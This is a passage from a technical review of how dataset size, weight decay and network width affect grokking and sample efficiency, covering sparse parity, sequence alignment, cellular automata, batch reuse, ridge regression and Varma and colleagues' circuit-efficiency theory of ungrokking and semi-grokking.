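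Both networks were trained on full batches, using every one of their examples once per update. The smaller set's advantage therefore didn't come from batch noise or from more repetitions per update.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling bias, meaning the accidental patterns in a random sample. In a two-layer network, the first layer must learn which positions matter, but its gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights, which start very small, so learning is slow until those weights grow. Accidental correlations between inputs and labels are stronger in a small sample, so the second layer's weights grow sooner and the first layer then learns faster.

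They prove a version of this for a simplified network that learns the product of two hidden positions out of d. Accidental correlations in a sample of n examples have a size of about 1/√n, while the real correlation that drives the second layer is about 1/d. When n is between d and d², the accidental correlations therefore drive the second layer at least as strongly. Training begins on the sample and switches to the full set of inputs once the second layer is large enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds the total number of updates by a multiple of (nd)^(1/4), so a sample 100 times smaller lowers the bound about threefold. The theorem shows that a small sample can speed up the start of training, but not that it is enough to learn the rule, because the second phase uses every possible input.

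Several experiments support the explanation:

- **Random labels.** Networks that first trained on a small set with random labels later learned the real task faster, by about as much as networks that had started with true labels. The first phase could not have taught them anything about the rule.
- **Balanced inputs.** Removing accidental imbalances in the small set's inputs, and in the inputs belonging to each label, left the speed-up intact. So the benefit doesn't come from easy clues such as one position being +1 more often.
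- **Rescaled layers.** Starting with a smaller first layer and larger later layers closed the gap between small and large datasets on sparse parity. Separate learning rates for the two layers also reduced it greatly.

The smaller dataset trained faster even after Liu and colleagues tuned the overall learning rate for each setting, but its advantage shrank or disappeared once each layer had suitable settings of its own. This shows that the larger dataset was slower under a standard recipe, but not that it is harder to learn from in general. Liu and colleagues still see a practical benefit in the small dataset, because training on it worked well over a wider range of settings.

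They found that the effect grew with network depth and task difficulty and shrank with network width. They know of no such saving in linear regression and doubt that it would be visible in ordinary web text, which already contains many near-duplicates.

### A task with a best dataset size

In the experiments of So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, more data first sped up generalisation and then slowed it down. Their main task comes from the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align two genetic sequences. Given two strings of five letters from A, C, G and T, a small transformer has to produce a 6 × 6 matrix of scores. The edges of the matrix are fixed, and every other entry is the largest of three values:

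- the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5

An answer counts as correct only if the whole matrix is right.

So and colleagues trained on ten dataset sizes, from 200 to 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs of strings. They usually ran five seeds per size, with a batch size of 160 and a limit of 50,000 updates, and recorded when training and validation accuracy crossed several thresholds up to 98%. Validation accuracy reached the high thresholds in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size. With larger datasets, training and validation accuracy rose almost together, but both took more updates to reach them.

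This slowdown didn't occur in three-digit multiplication, where the number of updates fell as n grew and then stayed roughly level, up to 500,000 examples. But larger datasets slowed the network down when it had to write out the partial products of a four-digit multiplication before the final answer. The slowdown therefore depends on the particular task and output format, even within multiplication.

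On the alignment task, the slowdown persisted with different network depths, shorter strings, other batch sizes and weaker weight decay, although the best n changed. There was less evidence without weight decay, because fewer runs reached the high thresholds.

### Memorising a random suffix

Surprisingly, adding examples also let networks fit the whole training set in fewer updates, around the dataset sizes at which they began to generalise a little. The reason, So and colleagues suggest, is that a partly learned rule already predicts parts of many training examples, leaving the network less to memorise.

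To examine this, they appended four random bits to each target matrix and kept them fixed throughout training. The alignment rule doesn't determine these bits, so the network can only memorise them. With few examples, accuracy on the matrices and on the random bits rose at similar times, while validation accuracy stayed low. With many examples, the network learned the long matrices before the four bits.

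Early in training, accuracy on the training matrices was roughly equal to validation accuracy plus accuracy on the random bits. This fits the idea that rule learning and memorisation both contribute at that stage. But the random bits are a separate target, so they don't measure how much of each matrix the network memorised. Memorising the random bits took more updates as n grew, which may partly explain why large datasets slow training.

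### Rule 90 and accidental clues

To find out why some tasks slow down and others don't, So and colleagues next used elementary cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Given a ring of 20 cells, the network had to produce the next eight rows. The format was the same for every rule, so differences in output length could not explain the results.

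Under Rule 90, a new cell is 1 if its left and right neighbours differ. Under Rule 150, it is 1 if an odd number of the three old cells are 1. Rule 110 is less regular. So and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about a new cell disappears, in bits, for someone who sees at most a given number of the old cells:

| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells | Effect of more data |
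|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 | faster, then level |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | slower once n is large |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | rarely generalises within the budget |

A network can pick up small clues to Rule 110 from the start because five of the rule's eight possible neighbourhoods produce a 1, but it has no such clues to Rule 90 until it combines two cells. In a finite sample, though, some individual cells happen to predict Rule 90's output slightly better than chance. These chance correlations weaken as n grows, which So and colleagues propose is why large datasets slow learning of Rule 90.

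They tested the idea by deliberately adding clues to the training data. Some networks trained only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones among the 20 cells. In a random row with 14 ones, a cell has a 32% chance of becoming 1 if its left neighbour is 1, compared with 74% if that neighbour is 0. A single cell is then informative, although the rule hasn't changed. With large datasets, these networks reached 98% accuracy on unbiased rows in far fewer updates than networks trained on such rows.

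In a further experiment at n = 2,000, So and colleagues removed the clues. They built pairs of datasets with identical outputs but different starting rows. In one dataset of each pair, the balanced one, they chose the starting rows so that no single cell predicted anything in the first step. Over nine runs each, networks took longer on average to fit the balanced dataset. This experiment measured only training accuracy, so it doesn't show that accidental clues speed up generalisation. Both interventions also changed other properties of the inputs. Nobody has measured such clues in the alignment task.

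This explanation differs from Liu and colleagues' account, in which accidental correlations help by enlarging a layer, even when the labels are random. Both mechanisms could operate, perhaps to different degrees in different tasks. One way to compare them would be to repeat the Rule 90 sweep with learning rates tuned separately for each layer and each n. If the slowdown disappeared, layer growth would be the more likely cause.

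### Runs missing from the averages

So and colleagues acknowledge that the mean crossing times in their main sweeps leave out censored runs and so apply only to runs that succeeded. Suppose two of five networks generalise after 8,000 updates at one dataset size and the other three never do, while at a larger size all five generalise after 10,000. The smaller dataset would have the lower average, although most of its runs failed. If failures were more common with small datasets, the true best n would be larger than the curves suggest, and if they were more common with large ones, the true slowdown would be worse.

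The 98% threshold is also coarse. Each evaluation uses 80 examples, so a network passes with at most one mistake. A network with a true accuracy of 95% would pass a single evaluation about 9% of the time. So and colleagues count the first pass even if accuracy later falls.

### What "faster" means in each design

| Comparison | What the faster learner does |
|---|---|
| Different networks, same n and batch size | Generalises from that training set in fewer updates |
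| Different networks, one pass over fresh data | Needs fewer updates and fewer fresh examples, with no way to separate the two |
| Same network, different batch sizes | Reaches the target in fewer updates, possibly by processing more examples |
| Same network, different n, constant batch size | Needs fewer updates and processes fewer examples, but may repeat each one more often |
| Same network, different n, full batches | Needs fewer passes over its own training set |

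Showing that one network needs fewer distinct examples than another requires training both on a range of dataset sizes, n, at a stated training budget. Showing that a network learns faster on a smaller training set isn't enough, because that compares two datasets for one network.

As with Song and Ye's results, changing the unit can reverse the comparison. In the alignment task, an epoch takes about 31 updates with 5,000 examples and 625 with 100,000. If the larger dataset needed twice as many updates, it would need a tenth as many epochs. When So and colleagues plotted their results by epoch, the intermediate optimum disappeared, and larger datasets needed fewer epochs throughout.

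## Why few examples can still require many updates

A training set can have enough examples to single out one rule but too few for gradient descent to find that rule in a reasonable number of updates. Theorists call this a statistical-computational gap, in which a fast method needs far more examples than a search with unlimited computation. The standard example is sparse parity, the task on which Liu and colleagues found that a small sample sped up training.

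### Three hidden bits out of 50

Suppose each input is a row of 50 random bits, and the label records whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. The learner doesn't know which three, so there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possibilities. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 19,600 ≈ 14.3 bits of information. Each label supplies at most one bit, so no method can always succeed with fewer than 15 examples.

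A learner with enough computing power can check every candidate against the training set and discard those that get a label wrong. Each wrong candidate matches a random example's label half the time, so on average about 19,599/2ⁿ wrong candidates remain after n examples. That is 0.6 after 15 examples, 0.02 after 20 and 0.0006 after 25. A computer can check all the candidates in a fraction of a second.

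As problems get larger, the search grows much faster than the amount of data needed. With ten hidden bits out of 300, about 60 bits of information identify the rule, but there are 1.4 × 10¹⁸ candidates to check.

Some methods avoid the search. The label is the sum of the hidden bits modulo 2, so each example gives a linear equation in 50 unknowns, and a computer can solve the equations quickly once it has slightly more than 50 examples. A few wrong labels break this method. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) cites a widely held conjecture that, for methods that tolerate a constant share of wrong labels, computation must grow roughly as the total number of bits raised to a power proportional to the number of hidden bits.

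Exhaustive search is also a useful check in experiments. If a network fails to learn the three-bit rule from 100 examples, running the search on the same examples will almost certainly show that they determine the rule. In that case, the network failed because of its training method, not because the data lacked information.

### Why gradients carry so little signal

Gradient descent works by making small improvements, but almost none are available in sparse parity. If the hidden bits are 3, 17 and 42, the parity of any other set, such as 3, 17 and 41, matches the label on exactly half of all inputs. Finding two of the three bits therefore predicts the label no better than chance.

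Michael Kearns's 1998 statistical-query model makes this precise. The learner can query only averages over all inputs, not individual examples. For instance, it can query how often the label is 1 when bit 3 is 1. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. A gradient is a list of such averages, one per parameter.

More examples correspond to a smaller tolerance, because the error of an average over n examples is typically proportional to 1/√n. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) uses a version of the model in which the tolerance depends on n. If the true share of inputs with some property is p, the answer may be off by up to √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1/n if that is larger.

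Suppose each query estimates the average of the label, written as +1 or −1, times a function of the input with values between −1 and 1. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of the function's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, which corresponds to about 100 examples, at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates would give an average that differs from zero by more than the tolerance. An answer of zero therefore rules out at most 100 candidates, so in the worst case the learner needs at least 196 queries.

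Edelman and colleagues apply this argument to a network during training. They show that for at least one of the candidate rules,

chance that training depends on the rule at all ≤ 2 × parameters × updates / (τ² × number of candidates)

1/τ² represents the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. A network trained on few examples can therefore succeed only if it has many parameters, goes through many updates, or happens to start with favorable parameters.

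The proof assumes uniformly random inputs, a loss such as squared error, and an adversary that can add noise of size up to τ to every component of every gradient. It covers both fresh and reused batches. Ordinary training has sampling error but no adversary, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

The bound also doesn't constrain the three-bit task, because even for a network with ten neurons (521 parameters) and 100 examples, the right-hand side exceeds 1 at the first update. For ten hidden bits out of 300, a network with 1,000 neurons, 10,000 examples and 100,000 updates would have less than a 0.1% chance of success, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows, but it doesn't give the number of updates a particular small task takes.

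### Hidden progress

Gradient descent does learn sparse parity if it gets enough data, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains how. At the start of training, the average gradient for weights on the hidden bits differs slightly from the gradient for weights on the other bits. Repeated updates amplify this difference, which the paper calls a Fourier gap, until the neuron responds mainly to the hidden bits. Accuracy stays near chance for most of this time, so it doesn't reveal the progress.

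For k hidden bits out of d, the gap is only roughly d^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting it requires a sampling error smaller than that, which takes about d^(k−1) examples. With four hidden bits out of 50, that is 50³ = 125,000 examples, even though 18 bits of information are enough to identify the rule.

According to Edelman and colleagues' summary of the 2022 results, the network's width doesn't have to grow with d, but training needs about d^k fresh examples, many more than exhaustive search needs. Barak and colleagues also saw grokking when they trained on a fixed set of examples. Gromov notes in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) that they saw it in networks with few parameters as well as many.

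### Trading examples for width

A neuron needs fewer examples to find the hidden bits if it starts with non-zero weights on only a few bits and those include the hidden ones. With four hidden bits out of 50, a neuron that starts with non-zero weights on ten random bits has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of including all four. If it does, it needs on the order of 10³ = 1,000 examples to find them instead of 50³ = 125,000. A wide network is likely to contain some of these neurons because it has so many.

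Edelman and colleagues prove that networks can make this trade:

| Number of bits each neuron starts on | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all d bits | independent of d | about d^(k+1) |
| A fixed number, whatever d is | about d^k | about d² log d |

The number of updates doesn't grow with d in either case. The wide network searches in parallel, so it needs more computation per update instead. This theorem requires an even number of hidden bits, which excludes the three-bit task, and it lets the learning rate and weight decay differ between layers and updates. When neurons start on fewer bits than the rule uses, Edelman and colleagues prove that one update creates a part of the network that approximately computes the parity, but not that the whole network goes on to learn it.

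They then tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs. The tasks had three or four hidden bits out of 50 to 300, the training sets had 100 to 1 million examples, and the two-layer networks had 10 to 100,000 neurons. They ran each combination 50 times, with batches of 32 examples and up to 100,000 updates per run. A run succeeded if its error on 10,000 test inputs fell to 10% or less.

Wider networks consistently succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and updates. At some dataset sizes, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% as width increased. Many networks learned from far fewer than d^k examples, but near the smallest workable dataset sizes they grokked and needed many more updates.

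Starting each neuron on two random bits also helped. With three hidden bits out of 50, each neuron has a 0.24% chance of starting on two of the three. The chance that at least one neuron does so is about 2% in a network of 10 neurons and 91% in a network of 1,000.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether learning depends on a few neurons with lucky starting weights. They trained a network with 100 neurons on a task whose answer depends on five hidden bits out of 50. They then kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset those neurons to their starting values and trained them again. This small network learned quickly, while most networks of the same size with new random weights did not.

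More data didn't always help. In some settings, networks began to succeed as n grew, then failed at larger n, then succeeded again. Edelman and colleagues don't explain this, but they found that where these transitions occurred depended on weight decay, and that the pattern disappeared in wider networks. Part of the reason may be the accidental correlations that Liu and colleagues later studied, which are weaker in larger samples.

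The experiments can't show how close a network can get to the information limit, because their smallest training set had 100 examples, more than three times the limit of about 28 for the largest task. Edelman and colleagues say that their grid is too coarse to measure how the smallest workable n depends on width. They tuned the recipe on one setting, three hidden bits out of 200 with 10,000 neurons, and used it in every experiment. The number of passes varied from 32,000 with 100 examples to about three with a million.

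Width also helped on ordinary data, in 16 classification tasks based on tables of measurements. But with 1% of the training data, random forests, which combine many decision trees, had a lower error than the best network on 14 of them, though sometimes only slightly.

### What a reused batch can reveal

Experiments on repeated data, such as Charton and Kempe's, showed that networks can learn more from reused examples than from fresh ones. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen because a second update on the same batch carries information that an update on a fresh batch lacks.

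In the simplest case, each input consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the label depends only on the input's component z along one hidden direction. One such label is y = z³ − 3z. The first update moves a neuron's weights along the average of label times input. The average of y × z is zero, because z⁴ and 3z² both average 3, so the update makes no progress towards the hidden direction. The same problem recurs with each fresh batch, and training on one new example at a time takes on the order of d² updates.

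When a batch is reused, the first update adds a small multiple of each training input to the weights, scaled by that input's label. When the same input is used again, the neuron's response to it already depends on its label. The second gradient therefore contains nonlinear functions of the label, such as y³, and the average of y³ × z is 324. Dandi and colleagues also use the term "hidden progress", but for a change in the neuron's responses to its training inputs rather than the gradual growth of weights that Barak and colleagues found.

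For a broad class of rules, two updates on one batch provably give the network a measurable overlap with the hidden directions, using a number of examples proportional to d. In simulations with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, two updates on the same batch revealed the direction for a cubic rule of this type. Training on fresh batches did not reveal it, although it used more distinct examples.

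The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, a fixed second layer and very large d. It shows only that the network has started to find the direction. Reaching high accuracy takes more training, and a number of additional examples proportional to d is enough for that.

Reusing a batch doesn't help with every rule. If the label is the same for z and −z, no function of the label correlates with z, so a fixed number of updates on a batch of this size can't find the direction. The product z₁z₂z₃, the closest counterpart of a three-bit parity, is hard to learn for a similar reason. Flipping the signs of any two factors leaves the product unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with z₁, z₂ or z₃ alone. Dandi and colleagues expect the general limits on statistical queries to hold for reused batches. Reuse avoids only the stricter limits on methods that multiply the label itself by functions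 of the input.

Later theory suggests that reusing examples has more than one benefit. Kovačević and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which using each example twice transforms the labels in a similar way and reduces the amount of data needed. But they point out that this can't explain why full-batch training saves a logarithmic factor in their own result, because transforming the labels doesn't remove that factor for their activation function.

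### Modular addition before and after feature learning

Gradient descent on modular addition also fails to use all the information in the training examples at first. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues study two-layer networks that square each neuron's input. Early in training, these networks can stay close to the kernel regime, where a network behaves like a combination of fixed functions, one for each training example. They prove that a wide enough network in this regime can fit its training set perfectly.

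The proof that such a network needs a constant fraction of the table uses a symmetry. The input symbols are arbitrary, so the real addition table is exactly as hard to learn as any version with the symbols renamed. A combination of n fixed functions can't fit all of these versions well. If n is below some constant fraction of the p² pairs, the expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

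This result applies to squared error, and a network can have a large squared error and still give the right answer every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy but have not proved it. The theorem also doesn't give the value of the constant share.

The second half of the analysis covers networks that have left the kernel regime and fit the training set with nearly the largest possible margin for the size of their largest parameter. The margin is the smallest amount by which the correct logit exceeds the next highest one. With n training examples, the test error of these networks is at most on the order of √(p^(5/3)/n), apart from logarithmic factors. On the order of p^(5/3) examples are therefore enough, and their share of the table is proportional to p^(−1/3). This share shrinks slowly, since halving it takes a modulus p eight times as large. For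 p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640, or 21% of the table, but this doesn't predict how much data is needed because the bound's constants are unknown.

The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds such a network, or how many updates it would take. The evidence that gradient descent can find one is experimental. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on 2p^(5/3) pairs with a very weak penalty on the largest parameter, and the networks generalised. The functions that define the kernel regime barely changed until the networks had fitted their training sets, then changed a great deal. The same happened in a one-layer transformer.

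Smaller initial parameters made the networks leave the kernel regime earlier and could remove the gap between fitting and generalising, but they also delayed generalisation.

### A provable delay in ridge regression

Grokking can also happen in a model with no features to learn. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove this in *To Grok Grokking* for ridge regression, which fits a linear function by minimising squared error plus a weight-decay penalty. Their model has more parameters than examples, starts from random weights and trains by full-batch gradient descent.

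The training examples constrain only some combinations of the parameters, and gradient descent quickly adjusts these to fit the data. The other combinations keep their random starting values, except that weight decay shrinks them by a fraction ηλ (learning rate times weight decay) per update. These values don't affect the training loss, but they do affect predictions on new inputs, so the model generalises only when decay has removed most of them.

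For normally distributed inputs and a target of length 1, the calculation gives

test crossing time ≥ ln((m − n)ν² / (8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

where m is the number of parameters, ν² the variance of their starting values and ε the test loss that counts as generalising. With m = 1,000, n = 100, ν² = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ gives at least 12,000 updates, and 10⁻⁶ gives at least 1.2 million. The bound on the time needed to fit the training set doesn't depend on weight decay, and works out to about 1,500 updates. So the same 100 examples can lead to a delay of any length, depending on λ.

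Xu and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the crossing time is proportional to 1/λ. However, their threshold of 0.01 was easy to reach, because with these settings a model that always outputs zero has an average test loss of 1/m = 0.001. The experiments therefore measure how long the random starting values take to decay, not whether the model has learned the target.

This delay comes from weight decay slowly removing the effect of the random starting parameters, not from a search as in sparse parity. If the parameters start at zero, decay has nothing to remove, and training without it leads directly to the solution that the random start approaches slowly. A long delay between fitting and generalising is therefore not evidence that a rule is computationally hard to find.

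The theorem assumes that the target is exactly linear in the model's features, that the labels have no noise, that n is large enough for the final solution to generalise, and that weight decay is small but not zero. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2024) had earlier found grokking in linear models without weight decay, but Xu and colleagues describe that analysis as non-rigorous and limited to normally distributed data with about as many features as examples.

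Very weak weight decay may prevent generalisation altogether when labels are noisy or the model can't represent the target exactly, and the current proof doesn't cover these cases. Xu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to output zero for every input and found that the delay depended on the settings in a similar way. That target is a special case, since weight decay alone pushes a network towards it. They leave open whether anyone can prove such a delay for a network that first fits its data in the kernel regime and learns features later, as networks appear to do on modular addition.

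## Comparing circuits at convergence by parameter norm and critical dataset size

A circuit can take a million updates to form and still end up producing nearly all of a network's output. Under weight decay, the balance between two circuits at convergence depends on their efficiency, which is the size of the correct logits each produces for a given parameter norm. Varma and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 to explain grokking. Researchers can use efficiency to compare finished circuits without counting updates. It also leads to the critical dataset size, the number of training examples at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient.

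### Why weight decay favours efficient circuits

After a network has fitted its training set, larger logits still lower the training loss, but weight decay penalises the larger parameters needed to produce them. Training converges where slightly larger logits would lower the loss by as much as they would raise the penalty.

When two circuits both fit the training set, the network can get the same training logits from either one, but the penalty on parameter norm is smaller if more of the logits come from the circuit that needs less norm. Varma and colleagues use this to explain grokking. The memorising circuit forms faster but needs more norm than the generalising circuit, so training first fits the data by memorisation and later shifts towards the generalising circuit.

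Two circuits can be compared by imagining both scaled until their logits have the same average size. The circuit with the smaller parameter norm at that scale is more efficient. Dividing logits by parameter norm would be a less stable measure, because the ratio can change when the same circuit is scaled up or down.

### A model with two circuits

Varma and colleagues illustrate the theory with a model in which each circuit is a fixed lookup table. Both tables give the right answers on the training set. On test inputs, the generalising table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. Training adjusts only two weights:

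logits = w_G × generalising logits + w_M × memorising logits

Let P_G and P_M be the norms of the two circuits when their weights are 1. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every parameter multiplies the outputs by 2^κ. The model therefore gives a circuit with weight w a norm of P × w^(1/κ). With weight decay of strength α, the total loss is

training loss + (α/2) × (P_G² × w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² × w_M^(2/κ))

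The training loss depends only on w_G + w_M, because the tables agree on the training set. At the optimum, moving a little weight from one circuit to the other must leave the penalty unchanged too. If κ is below 2, this means

α × P_G² × w_G^(2/κ − 1) = α × P_M² × w_M^(2/κ − 1)

and therefore

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

In the simulations, κ is 1.2, so the exponent is 3. A generalising circuit that needs half as much norm ends up with eight times the weight.

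Each weight in the model is the product of two factors, so that the speed at which each circuit is learned can be controlled. Each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows learning. The generalising circuit's non-zero factor starts at 0.005 in two of the three simulations and at 1 in the third, while the memorising circuit's always starts at 1.

| P_G | P_M | Starting factor, generalising circuit | w_G / w_M at the optimum | Test loss in the simulation |
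|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 8 | falls late, as in grokking |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | falls together with training loss |
| 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1/8 | stays high |

The first two rows have the same optimum, although the generalising circuit took about 2,500 updates to become noticeable in one and grew immediately in the other. In this model, the final balance depends only on P_G, P_M and κ, because the starting factors and the learning rate don't appear in the formula for w_G / w_M, and α cancels out. The main argument against ranking finished circuits by updates is that the number of updates depends on how training reaches the optimum, which doesn't affect the final balance.

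The argument is weaker when κ is above 2. The best solution then gives all the weight to the most efficient circuit, but a network that already relies entirely on memorisation can get stuck, because giving the generalising circuit a tiny weight would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the training loss. Whichever circuit forms first could remain permanently, so learning speed would affect the outcome. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a memorising circuit might persist because it is learned faster.

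### Deriving the critical dataset size

Suppose a network has converged on n examples and the experimenter adds one more. The parameters can stay as they are if the network already answers the new example correctly. Otherwise they have to change, and on average the new solution needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits. The required norm shouldn't decrease, because a solution that fits all n + 1 examples with a smaller norm would also have been better for the original n.

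A generalising circuit's norm shouldn't depend on the training set size n, because the circuit answers each new example correctly, while a memorising circuit gets almost every new example wrong, so its norm should rise with n. Memorising a handful of examples should require a smaller norm than building a circuit that can add. If the memorising circuit's norm exceeds the generalising circuit's at some larger n, the two norms are equal at a point in between, called the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues note that on a task with few possible inputs, even the full set of them may be too small for the memorising circuit's norm to overtake the other.

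The strength of weight decay, α, shouldn't affect the critical dataset size as long as it isn't zero, because it cancels out of the balance between the circuits. If α is zero, both sides of the balance equation are zero and the model makes no prediction.

The critical dataset size comes from comparing the parameter norms of two finished circuits. It is not the sample complexity of either circuit, since only a learning procedure has a sample complexity. If an architecture could store answers using less norm, its critical dataset size would be higher, even if its generalising circuit were the same. The kernel-regime lower bounds in *Why Do You Grok?* do concern sample complexity, because they involve no second circuit.

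Several papers use similar names for a different quantity. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) uses "critical data size" for the smallest dataset on which networks generalise on modular addition. Generalisation took about 3,500 steps at that size and about 500 with more data. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures a "coverage threshold" for grokking in a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, and finds that the threshold depends more on the modulus than on how the task combines its operations. Thresholds found by watching for generalisation measure how much data a network needs to generalise within a given number of training steps. They can be far above the critical dataset size, because a network may take a very long time to find its generalising circuit even when that circuit is more efficient.

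### Measuring the norm of each circuit

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They used one-layer transformers trained full-batch on addition mod 113.

To measure the memorising circuit's parameter norm, every training example was given a random label. This left no rule to learn, so the network's whole norm at convergence was attributed to memorisation.

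For the generalising circuit, they trained on large parts of the table and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the logits' norm came from the trigonometric circuit. To calculate this share, they listed the network's logits for all 113 candidate answers on all 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million numbers. The trigonometric circuit can produce only combinations of 56 patterns of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. They projected the list onto these patterns to get the trigonometric part, and counted the remainder as memorisation.

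They trained many memorising and generalising networks with different seeds, dataset sizes (n) and strengths of weight decay. To keep the logits roughly fixed, they sorted the networks into six groups by the size of the correct logit and plotted parameter norm against n within each group. The norm rose with n for the memorising networks and stayed flat for the generalising ones, as the theory predicts.

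Rohin Shah, a co-author of the study, later explained in written answers to the software company Arize AI how Varma and colleagues estimated the critical dataset size from these results. The generalising networks usually had norms between 27 and 33, and memorising networks reached that range with 500 to 1,000 examples, so that was the estimate. It is 4–8% of the table, far below the 3,000 examples that Huang and colleagues' widest networks needed to generalise within their budget. The estimate is rough because, by Shah's account, Varma and colleagues compared overall ranges of norms rather than networks with equal logits.

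Song and Ye measured memorisation time with random labels and found that it grew exponentially with the share of a network's storage capacity that the labels filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs at 10% of capacity and about 1,030 at 40%. These times don't show how large a parameter norm a network needs at convergence.

### Ungrokking

If there is a critical dataset size, a network that has learned to add should lose this ability when its training set shrinks below that size, because memorising the remaining examples then takes a smaller parameter norm than adding does. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until every answer was correct, continued training on a small random subset, and measured test accuracy at convergence.

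One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. With 800 to 1,000 examples, some networks settled at a test accuracy of around 70%. This roughly agrees with the range of 500 to 1,000 estimated from the norms, which is a quite different measurement. The theory predicts the collapse but not the dataset size at which it happens, as Varma confirmed in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast *AXRP*.

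Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay. The curves of final test accuracy against subset size almost coincided, which supports the prediction that α cancels out. They also tried nine other tasks, including modular arithmetic and permutation groups, training for 100,000 updates on each subset. On most of these tasks, accuracy again fell at the same subset size at every weight decay strength.

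Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new task. But in ungrokking, the second phase of training adds no new task or examples, and the network had already seen every pair that it later gets wrong. This is a problem for some other explanations of grokking. If networks generalised late only because the right internal representation is hard to find, removing training examples should not make a network lose that representation once it has found it.

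The method also saves time, because the network starts with a generalising circuit instead of having to form one. Varma and colleagues used these runs to measure how the balance between the circuits changes with n. Among networks of similar norm, the ratio of the trigonometric part of the correct logit to the memorising part rose steadily with n, over six orders of magnitude. The split is imperfect. Both circuits raise the same correct logits on the training set, so the projection probably counts some of the memorising circuit's output as trigonometric.

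### Semi-grokking

If the two circuits are equally efficient and κ is below 2, the model predicts that a mixture of both will persist. Varma and colleagues reasoned that a network trained near the critical dataset size might therefore make a late jump to partial test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking.

Semi-grokking is hard to observe because training becomes extremely slow near the critical dataset size. They therefore chose 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size, and ran ten seeds at each, hoping that the circuits would happen to be evenly matched in some of the 200 runs. At least six runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and the example they show finished at 83% test accuracy.

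Many other runs stayed at partial test accuracy for millions of updates and then generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million updates and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. An experimenter who stopped at 15 million updates would have counted this run as semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues expect that many of the runs that ended at partial accuracy would also have generalised if trained longer. The six clear cases are therefore evidence of very long plateaus, but not of a stable mixture.

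In the two-circuit model, every test input has the same logits, so accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% as soon as w_G exceeds w_M. Varma told Filan that accuracy in real networks passes through intermediate values because the generalising circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others.

The 2023 paper also describes repeated spikes in test accuracy during semi-grokking. In answers to Arize AI about Varma and colleagues' work, Shah said that a bug in the plotting code probably caused these spikes. Shah had no specific explanation for why the training loss also fluctuated, but suggested that training might be switching between two circuits of similar efficiency.

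### The starting point can change the result

Semi-grokking and ungrokking give different critical dataset sizes, though these should be similar if the final state depends only on the task, the architecture and n. One network trained from random parameters reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started with a generalising circuit settled at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified" concept, because the starting parameters and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

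Networks that started with a generalising circuit always converged to a lower training loss than networks that started from random parameters. Training from a random start had therefore missed a better solution, even when it appeared to have converged.

This limits the claim that learning speed doesn't matter. Speed doesn't affect the comparison between two given circuits, but the course of training can still influence which circuits form. Experimenters should therefore measure the critical dataset size from both starting points and report both results.

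A circuit's efficiency can also change during training. In a grokking run that Varma and colleagues examined, the correct logits from both circuits grew between updates 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell. Measuring the norms during this period would have made the circuits look less efficient than they later became.

### Objections to the two-circuit account

Efficiency varied a lot between seeds. Varma and colleagues suggest this is partly because networks use different key frequencies for addition, and some sets of frequencies may need less norm than others. Each run would then have its own critical dataset size. The variation can also hide the relationship between norm and logits. A larger norm went with larger logits among networks with the same seed and n but different weight decay, but didn't seem to across all the generalising networks. Comparisons should therefore use the same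 seeds where possible.

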